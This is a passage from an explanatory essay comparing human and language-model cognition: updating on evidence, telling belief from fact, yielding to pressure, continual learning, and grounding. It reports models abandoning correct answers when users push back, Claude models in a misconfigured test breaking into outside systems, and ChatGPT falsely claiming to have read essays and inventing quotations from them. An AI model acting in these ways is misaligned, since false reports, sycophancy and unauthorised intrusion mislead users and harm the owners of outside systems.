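The conditions were not quite equal. Both the people and GPT-5 had instructions to give first impressions, but GPT-5 did its default amount of hidden reasoning before each answer. It may also have had information about who won, although the prompt told it to answer as if the election were still undecided. Even so, the comparison does not support the claim that people's probabilities are more coherent than a model's.

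Reasoning models can still update badly on a less tidy problem. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the second check to a model's written working by comparing its confidence at the start with its confidence at the end. The model fails if its starting opinion predicts which way it will move. Moving further towards whatever it already favoured would be entrenchment, like that of a person who finds support for their opinion in everything they read. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to reasoning models searching for the best candidate among many biochemical combinations, and found the opposite fault, over-reaction to new results. This pattern appeared both in the beliefs the models expressed in their working and in those implied by their choices, and none of them did as well as the best statistical program. Base-rate neglect also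 amounts to over-reaction, so people share this fault at least in kind.

### What someone believes and what is true

People also keep track of what others believe, including things they themselves know to be false. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish belief from knowledge and from fact, using 13 tasks they first described in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). Some tasks ask whether a statement is true, some ask whether the speaker or a third person believes it, and some concern what one person knows about another's knowledge. The most revealing task asks, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models said yes less often when X was false.

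Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten open-weight models, 500 true and 500 false statements, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were right 28 percentage points more often on true statements than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more often with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often on false statements.

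The models often checked whether the statement was true when they should have reported the speaker's opinion of it. On false statements, they were right 25 per cent of the time when they checked the facts in their working and 76 per cent of the time when they did not. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt that either required or forbade fact-checking. For the four positive verbs, such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false statements was 48 per cent with no instruction, 37 per cent when fact-checking was required and 81 per cent when it was forbidden.

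In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, much of the failure is therefore a failure of performance rather than competence. The models can usually report a false belief but tend to answer a different question. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models or any people. Adults make a milder mistake of the same kind, letting what they know influence their guesses about what others believe. But an adult who had just heard someone say "I believe that X" would be unlikely to deny half the time that the speaker believes X, and would need no instruction to answer correctly.

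### Giving way to a user

Models may also change an answer when a user merely objects. Whether they should depends on how much evidence the objection provides. If users asked "Are you sure?" equally often after right and wrong answers, the question would provide no information, and Bayes's rule would require no change. But users probably ask it somewhat more often after wrong answers, so a slight loss of confidence is reasonable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the question led models to change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers. When the user asserted something false, they changed 15 to 34 per cent. Some of those answers must have been wrong already, but between 13 and 27.5 per cent of the judgments, depending on the model, went from right to wrong.

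Repeating an objection adds very little evidence, so a system that follows Bayes's rule should barely change its beliefs when it hears the same objection a fourth time. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes, in each of which a user pressed the same demand over four turns. In one scene, a user who claimed to teach mathematics insisted that 5 × 9 is 54 and became contemptuous. The models gave in at some point in 22 per cent of the runs in the first three scenes and 34 per cent in the other six, which were harder. Newer and more capable models gave in less often, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 between capability and giving in.

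But only two of Parikh's scenes are about a plain fact. In the others, the user wants something like a false doctor's note, or approval of a plan to leave nursing school and run an online shop. A model that apologises for having warned the user counts as giving in, even if its estimate of the shop's prospects hasn't changed. *SPINE* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting only cases where the model started with the correct position. Under sustained pressure, models resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions. *SPINE* suggests that this is because developers train models to refuse unethical requests, but don't have equivalent training to make them stand by a correct fact.

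How hard a fact is to check also matters. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always stood by well-established facts, whatever the pressure. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. An answer doesn't become more likely to be true because it takes longer to refute. It makes sense to rely more on other people when one is unsure, but a model that did the extra work could have found the mistake.

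People give way too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who had heard everyone else in the room misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. They hardly ever did so when only one other person had misjudged it, which is closer to a model's situation with a single user. But the length of a line is easy to check, and the eight models hardly ever gave way on easily checked facts either.

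Models can also err by holding on to what they were first told. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet because of a set-up mistake. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems.

### The difference in December 2026

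It is false that language models can't revise probabilities in proportion to evidence. With written working, the best ones do it more exactly than most adults could, at least where the problem supplies the probabilities. Yielding to pressure may turn out to be a real difference, but Parikh put no people through the nine scenes, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' 22 and 34 per cent. The clearest candidate that remains is keeping someone's belief apart from the facts, and there too the human side is an expectation that nobody in these studies measured: *as of December 2026, adults can be expected to confirm nearly always that a speaker holds a false belief the speaker has just stated; ten language models with public weights, tested that year, did so about 48 per cent of the time, and about 81 per cent of the time when told not to check the facts.*

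## Learning from experience and keeping what was learned

A language model normally loses what it worked out in a conversation when the conversation ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who writes a paper with a model and later starts a follow-up. A human co-author would remember the first paper, but the model has no record of it unless the person puts it back in the context or the system saved notes. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge or skill during use and keeping it, without losing earlier knowledge.

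People who argue over whether models can learn often mean different things by "learn". Suppose Marta marks her seating plans with her own symbols, such as a triangle for a nut allergy and a double line between guests who aren't speaking, and explains them to a chatbot. It can read a new plan at once, because her explanation is in its context. If the program saves the explanation as a note, the chatbot can still read her plans next month. In both cases the network's weights stay the same. Training the model on her symbols would change its weights, and it could then read the plans with no explanation in its context. The context is roughly like a page on a person's desk, the saved note like a notebook, and the trained weights like memory.

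To test for memory alone, an examiner could teach the symbols on day 1 and present new plans on day 30, in a new session with no notes. The examiner would test older skills, such as French and arithmetic, before the lesson and on day 30. The examiner would then teach a second set of symbols to see whether it takes longer to learn than the first. A learner passes if it can read most of the new plans, has kept its older skills and learns the second set as fast as the first.

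The pass mark should be based on tests of people, because people forget too. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of meaningless syllables in the 1880s, found that after 31 days, having studied a list before saved him only about a fifth of the effort of relearning it. A chatbot with fixed weights keeps all its older skills but retains nothing of a new lesson, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

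### How new training overwrites old

An obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this causes a problem that even a network with two weights can show. Suppose the network estimates café bills by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by the other, then adding the results. Both weights are 5, so it correctly predicts that a coffee and a cake together cost 10. It then receives a new bill for a single coffee, which costs 4.

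| | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Coffee alone (true price 4) | Coffee and cake (true price 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After training on the new bill only | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| After training on both bills | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Training changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. The new bill has no cakes on it, so only the coffee weight changes, and the network's answer for the old bill becomes wrong. Weights of 4 and 6 would fit both bills, but training on the new bill alone can't produce them.

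In a large network, each weight affects the answers to many questions, so training on new material can ruin performance on the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rehearsal, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, reduces this problem but requires storing the old material and training on it again.

### How a network stops learning

Rehearsal deals with forgetting, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that a network that keeps training can also get worse at learning anything new. They drew pairs from the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, and was tested on 200 others. It then went on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each test covered only the current pair,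 so forgetting couldn't lower the score, and the later pairs were no harder than the early ones.

The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a fall from 89 to 77 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50.

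In another experiment, the network kept training on all its old pictures while the number of kinds grew from 5 to 100. It ended up 5 per cent less accurate than a network that started afresh on the same pictures, so rehearsal had not protected it. A simulated ant that was learning to walk did worse. Its surroundings never changed, and it improved for about 3 million time steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Developers also use the ant's training method to train language models on human feedback.

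Many units in the networks had gone dormant. A typical unit passes on a signal only when its weighted input is above zero. If training moves its weights so that the input is below zero for every example, the unit outputs nothing and contributes nothing to the error. Training then stops adjusting those weights, so the unit stays dormant. Other units had become nearly identical. The units in a new network vary randomly, and long training removes much of that variety.

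Dohare and colleagues restored the variety by resetting a few of the least-used units to random values throughout training. A reset unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the experiment with the growing number of kinds, resetting about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates removed the loss completely. A simpler method, penalising large weights, kept the ImageNet networks learning for at least 5,000 pairs.

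The fault therefore lies in the standard training methods, not in neural networks as such. The study did not include language models, because the many repeated training runs would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues also say that the loss may not appear when there are few tasks.

### Sutton and Javed's case

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the study, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. He thinks the main problem with today's systems is that they can't learn continually, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he says "continual learning" would once have made no sense because people assumed all learning was continual. He credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

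Sutton and his former student Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting. They call this the big world hypothesis. If they are right, no amount of training before release can replace learning during use, because no training set contains the habits of every office and family that will use the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that learning bit by bit is a large part of what makes human workers valuable.

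The case for this limitation is stronger than the cases about planning and belief, which relied on failed tests that newer models have often passed. Models fail the day-30 test because of how companies build and run them, so a cleverer model with fixed weights would fail in the same way.

But this argument applies only while a model's weights stay fixed, and Sutton doesn't expect that to last. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind resetting little-used units. That may be optimistic, since the experiments in *Nature* tested whether networks could still learn and mostly did not measure what the networks forgot. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn from their own experience. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design, in which every part keeps learning and each weight has its own adjustable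 rate of change.

### Notes and retraining

One reply is that companies can get the same results without changing the weights during use. Most systems with memory already work this way, and Akinrele and colleagues describe memory as still mostly outside the model.

*Learning on the Job*, a 2026 study, tested how much notes help agents whose weights never change. Without notes, Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4 per cent of its attempts. Notes on its own experience raised this to 10.3 per cent, and notes containing verified rules, which the system saved after a failure, raised it to 17.0 per cent. When Mistral Large read notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, it succeeded on 28.9 per cent. People can't pass on experience so easily. But the notes did not make the agent reliable. Tasks it had solved stayed solved 88 per cent of the time with the experience notes and 65 per cent with the rules.

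Notes also suit some lessons better than others. A short file can hold Marta's symbols but not her knack for reading her grandmother's handwriting. The file could include samples of the handwriting, but the model would have to process them from scratch each time.

Companies might prefer notes even if they could safely change the weights. *RADE* (2026) argues that continual learning covers several needs, which arise on different timescales and should not all be met in the same way. It also points out that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model. Marta can delete a file that lists her guests' allergies, but removing the list from a network's weights would be much harder.

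The other substitute is frequent retraining. Dohare and colleagues describe the usual practice as discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Retraining keeps a product up to date with public events, but it doesn't let the system that worked with Marta learn from that work. It helps her only if her symbols get into the training data, and even then she has to wait for the next release.

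### Models that change their weights

Researchers tried several ways of updating released models in 2026. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3, a small open model. One was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some of their test questions required the model to use the fact as well as repeat it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

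After the model was trained on the twentieth fact, it correctly answered 1 per cent of the questions about the first 19 if each fact had been repeated in fixed wording, and 46 per cent if each had been taught with 24 varied examples. To find out why, the researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the method separately for each stage.

| How the model learned the first fact | Still correct after ten facts taught by repetition (%) | Still correct after ten facts taught by varied examples (%) |
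|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model remembered a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later ones. As with the café bills, the new training caused the forgetting, and learning the old fact more thoroughly did nothing to protect it.

Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it. Typically, about 69 per cent of the increase from learning remained (on a logarithmic scale). Something like this may lie behind Ebbinghaus's savings, though a raised probability isn't the same as faster relearning. In practice, a note still worked much better. With the fact in its prompt, the unmodified model gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time, but the marking was more lenient.

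*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes writing sets of facts into released models. Rehearsal, or replaying a sample of the old material, raised retention of the first set after five later updates from 19.3 to 84.8 per cent. In another experiment, a larger model kept at least 92.8 per cent of its original score on every earlier set. But its recall of new sets fell from 76 per cent at the start of one run to 38 per cent at the end, and from 82 to 45 per cent in a second run. Older skills declined too, with a loss of 13.7 points on a test of finding the most sensible ending to a short passage.

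By the standard of the day-30 test, this model kept what it learned, lost some of what it knew before, and became a much slower learner. The method may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues let each weight move only within the range that rounds to its released value, so that the owner can restore the original model exactly. Each update uses up some of that range.

Nobody in these experiments waited a month, but that hardly matters because a network doesn't decay with time. The later updates damage what it learned, as a month of other experience might damage a person's memory.

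*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model as it moved from using software tools to financial questions to biology. One method left the weights alone and kept rewriting the model's instructions. It raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so rewriting instructions can erase earlier learning much as changing weights can. Another method trained the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones. It was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects. But methods of that kind were slow to replace outdated facts, a fault the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". None of the eight did well at both keeping most of what the model knew and replacing what had become false, which a good learner has to do.

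All of these models were small. The largest models may not do better, since Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting gets worse with size.

### How much experience learning takes

People also say that models need far more experience than a person to learn the same thing. Whether they keep what they learn is a separate question, because how much experience a learner needs doesn't determine how much it retains.

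Children learn their first language from far fewer words than language models are usually trained on. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. In BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. The first year's winning entries did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words, though the tests mostly concern grammar and basic comprehension, and entrants could train on the same text repeatedly. So a network can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Most of the extra text used to train models like Llama 3 presumably gives them knowledge that no child has.

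An adult brings decades of learning to a new task, so the fairer comparison is with a model that has finished its training. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, allow a direct comparison. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more moves than the median player who finished it.

Most people find the ARC-AGI-3 games hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions in which 458 members of the public had one attempt at each game they played. The published records cover 25 games, and players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one.

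*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best verified model scored 0.51 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The September model GPT-6 Astra had already used 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level, on average, than ARC Prize's human baseline. In a new game with fixed rules, the best models now learn from less experience than a typical successful human player.

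Language models learn a new game without changing their weights, so they keep only what stays in the context. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when run in ARC Prize's standard program. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) ("Two improvements by OpenAI raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by 188 per cent") explains that the program deleted the model's private working after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the working and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.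 Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

The newest models still depend on such help. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores in the standard program of 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Written notes can also provide much of the help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files as it plays. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model and no training on the test games.

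None of these scores measures performance on day 30. Someone who learned a game on Monday would probably remember the controls on Friday, but a model starting a new session without its files would have to discover them again.

### People who form no new memories

In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison kept most of his older knowledge, but for the rest of his life he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, a condition called anterograde amnesia. He could still hold a conversation, do crosswords and score normally on intelligence tests. He never came to recognise the psychologist Brenda Milner, who worked with him for decades.

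Molaison could clearly think, so Paul can't show that the chatbot can't think just by pointing out that it forgets. He could add that Molaison had learned from experience for 27 years before the operation, but a language model also learns a great deal before its developers fix its weights, so Paul would have to argue that training on text doesn't count as experience. Sutton would agree, since he holds that intelligence comes from acting in the world and learning from the results. But Paul's argument would then depend on how a system learned rather than on what it can remember.

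Molaison could also learn something that a model with fixed weights can't. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. He had kept much of his ability to acquire skills despite his amnesia, whereas a model without notes is no better after a month of practice. But a current model can keep a whole book in its context, while Molaison lost track of what he was doing when something distracted him.

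The difference that remains between most people and current models concerns the model without its notes, and keeping what it learns more than acquiring it: *as of December 2026, nearly all adults who learn a new skill can be expected to retain some of it a month later, without notes and with their older skills largely intact; language models in general use, with stored notes switched off, retain none of what they learned in an earlier conversation, and experimental models that write new material into their weights have generally forgotten much of it, lost some older skill or become worse at learning more.*

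## Connecting words to things in the world

Paul could revive his point about experience by saying that a language model has only dealt with words, not the things they are about. It can write a page about a wedding cake without having tasted or carried one. Researchers often say that such a model's words lack grounding, meaning a connection between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. But people have used the term for at least five different connections, and a model can have some of them without the others.

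### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the lifelong pen-pal, also named this problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters just leads to other strings. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard, although people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way by drawing on a language they already spoke and their knowledge of the world. Harnad argues that learning it as a first language this way would be impossible, because the learner could never connect the characters to anything except other characters.

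He concludes that some words must get their meanings by connecting to something that isn't a word, and that definitions can then supply the meanings of the others. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) found that about 10 per cent of the words in a dictionary are enough to define one another and all the rest.

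The argument depends on the learner having only shapes and rules for combining them. Harnad believed this was true of AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, but not of neural networks. He suggested that a network could help solve the problem by learning which visual features distinguish a horse from a donkey. A language model is a neural network, but if it receives only text, it seems to be in the dictionary learner's position.

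Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their example, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, though it has never seen a coconut or a tree.

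Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away eventually, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. This prediction has not held up well for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that models of the time often gave plausible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller's main conclusion was that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. If they are right, the castaways supply all the meaning in the octopus's messages, even if nobody ever catches it.

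This conclusion depends on the premise that patterns in text contain too little information about what the writers were describing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that form and meaning are not so separate. People tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and words for similar colours may occur together more often than words for very different ones. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that language models are too small to memorise most of their training text. A model therefore has to predict much of it, and its predictions will be better if it has learned something about what the text describes.

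### Five connections

If Marta and Paul bar the word "grounding", they can ask what would connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, and how anyone could tell.

| Connection | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Relations among words | The system infers that coconuts grow on trees and that a dropped one may crack |
| Links to internal images or maps | The system's internal states for different fruits differ in the way that the fruits do |
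| A causal link to the things | The system has a state that coconuts helped to cause, perhaps through other people's reports, and uses it to get facts about coconuts right |
| Sensory and motor skill | The system picks the coconut out of a fruit bowl and opens it |
| Taking part in a community | The system works out which coconut a speaker means, and accepts correction |

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of their own, which overlap with these. One is a link to a store of facts, such as the rules about blood infections in MYCIN, a 1970s medical program. The two researchers argue that only a link to the things themselves can solve Harnad's problem. Connecting a word to other words, to an internal picture or to a database only connects one representation to another, and someone still has to explain how the second representation comes to be about anything.

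Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, to show that rich sensory data would not be enough to connect words to things. Engineers collect lifetimes of recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would associate "coconut" with the look and weight of a coconut, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system's words can be about things even if it has no images or body, and that having them would not guarantee this. Their claim is about what words refer to, and doesn't imply that a system without eyes or hands can do everything a person can.

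### Maps learned from text

Language models clearly have the first of these connections, relations among words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that earlier networks already learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. "Age" is near "epoch" and far from "coffee". Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a position close to "queen". Søgaard finds it odd to deny that models have this kind of knowledge, since they match or surpass people at detecting synonyms and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

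These positions can also match the layout of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which researchers predicted the map coordinates of cities from the internal representations of several language models. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whom Søgaard cites, found similar maps of space and time in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Using simple probes, they could estimate from the network's activity where a place was or when a historical figure had lived.

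Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could use such a layout. They showed it some colour words with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light, and asked for the codes of other colours. They also typed out small grids with a special character marking positions such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 did well with the new colours. It also learned the directions from a few examples and applied them to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole set of directions. Remembering how people normally use "left" would not have helped with the rotated grids, so GPT-3 must have used the relations among the directions.

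Another study compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. A simple mathematical mapping could translate between their representations, which matched better the larger the networks were. The most natural explanation is that the texts and the images reflected the same world.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that some networks connect words to surroundings in their middle layers, which gather information about the surroundings from the input and use it to predict words. This happened in Transformers and one other modern design, but not in an older type of network that reads text in one direction.

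A matching layout does not show that a representation is about the thing it matches. Philosophers have pointed out since the 1920s that it is easy to find some structure-preserving mapping between two large collections of objects. Søgaard replies that the matches in language models are not trivial, because the measure of distance between words is fixed and the models use it to draw inferences. Models whose layouts match better also tend to perform better. Still, an internal map can be both useful and badly wrong, like the one in the network that gave taxi directions.

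### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth can learn about colour only from other people, much as a text-only model must. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about the causes of colour. Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults both expect two bananas or two stop signs to be more likely to match in colour than two cars. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that the two groups judge the similarity in meaning of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically.

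Blind and sighted people differ more on particular facts. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants judged a bear to be bigger than a cow. In another study, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also felt that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

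Blind people's knowledge may also depend more on language than sighted people's does. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, blind and sighted people decided whether strings of letters were words. Blind people were faster than sighted people at recognising words that are used in much the same way as many other words. Language models learn from such patterns of usage.

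Language models have similar knowledge of what they can't perceive. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that text provides a good deal of the information needed to predict these judgments. GPT-4 also grouped the same colour codes differently when asked in Russian than in English, so its colour categories depended partly on the language.

If people can use "red" correctly and talk about red things without having seen any, then neither people nor machines need sight to do so. This is consistent with Harnad's view, which requires only that some words connect to the senses. A blind person has felt heat, held fruit and heard doors slam, and can relate what others say about colour to those experiences. Harnad's later article *Language writ large* maintains that language models have no such sensory basis. The comparison with blind people therefore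 shows that text can teach a lot about colour to someone who has other senses. Models' colour maps are evidence that text can, to some extent, do the same for a learner with no senses.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Søgaard sorts the published views on whether language models grasp meaning into five positions.

| Position | Knows relations among words | Words refer to things | Reason |
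|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | Training deals only with the order of words |
| Relations only | Yes | No | Nothing connects the network of words to the world |
| Maps | Yes | Yes | The model's internal layout matches that of the world |
| Chains of speakers | Yes | Yes | The model got its words from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | People have judged the model's answers |

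Bender and Koller hold that language models have only form. Søgaard classes Cappelen and Dever among those who explain reference by chains of speakers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who hold that only chatbots can refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière do allow that a model that is not a chatbot may sometimes acquire reference from examples in its prompt. Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that both maps and chains contribute to reference, in chatbots and in models that are not chatbots. For example, maps may explain colour words better, and chains may explain names.

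Coelho Mollo and Millière start from theories of how a brain state comes to represent something. According to these theories, the state must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, through learning or natural selection. Smoke has no such function, so it doesn't represent fire, correctly or incorrectly. Some cells in the visual cortex do have the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

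Language models can have the causal connection at second hand, because the text they are trained on was written by people who had dealings with the world, and those dealings left traces in it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they heard about it from others, who may have heard about it from others themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain.

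The model's job is harder to establish. Training a model only to predict the next token rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But in later training on human feedback, people rate its answers partly for truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the job of stating facts. On their view, if it then says that Madrid is in Portugal, it has misrepresented Madrid, even though it has no sensors. They do not claim that it understands what it has said.

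The weakest step in the argument is from ratings to facts. Raters may reward an answer because it is true, but they may also reward it because it sounds true or agrees with them. If they often do that, the model's function may be to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model can have a function without performing it well, but they still need to show that giving true answers is part of the model's function.

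Søgaard objects to the claim that a model's words refer to things only after human feedback. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that the feedback changes none of its weights. The chatbot is then identical to the model before feedback, yet only the chatbot's words are supposed to refer to anything. If people put copies of both online, the words of some copies will refer and those of others will not, although no test of behaviour or weights could distinguish them. Søgaard calls this absurd. Someone who holds that history matters can accept it, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But then "refers" describes where a system came from, since the copies can all do exactly the same things.

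He also doubts that a chain of speakers is enough to connect words to things. Two models trained on the same text may both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has learned that people slam doors and the other because it associates doors with Benny. Both belong to the same chain, but only the first has learned something that will help it complete other sentences about slamming.

Others accept that models depend on people but draw a more negative conclusion. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply every connection between the words and the world. On this view, models add nothing to these connections and can only lose some of them by making things up. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link to things is the one that matters, but holds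 that the problem is unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the charge of dependence by arguing that relying on people explains how a model's words come to refer to things and doesn't show that they fail to.

### Meaningful sentences without intentions

Bender and Koller's definition ties meaning to what the speaker intends to communicate. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, language is meaningful only if its producer intends to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Bender rejects the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second on the basis of how people talk.

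A sentence can have a meaning that its speaker did not intend. In one example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse to give the patient there her medication in two hours. The doctor has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch has stopped. A nurse who gives Jane her medication two hours later has followed the instruction, though the doctor had something else in mind. Similarly, someone who says "bat" when they intend to say "racket" has still said "bat".

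Stone and Stojnić argue that a sentence is meaningful if it consists of conventional words with the right history and fits into a conversation in the usual ways, whether or not a mind produced it. They consider this a low bar. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it had read every word of them, but it had not, and it made up lines she had never written. Anyone who calls its claim false accepts that the sentence has its ordinary meaning.

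If they are right, Paul can't say that the chatbot's replies are meaningless, but he can still say that the chatbot means nothing by them. Stone and Stojnić leave that question open. To name a capacity, he would have to point to something else that members of a community do with language, such as working out which object a speaker is talking about, which soon requires sight when the objects are in a room.

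### LeCun's case and what images add

Language models can apparently infer some rules about the physical world that people rarely state, using what people write about things like trays, trains and spilled coffee. One such rule is that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has long argued that text can't teach how the physical world behaves, used this example in a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. He believed that no text explains the rule because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a vastly larger language model would therefore never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

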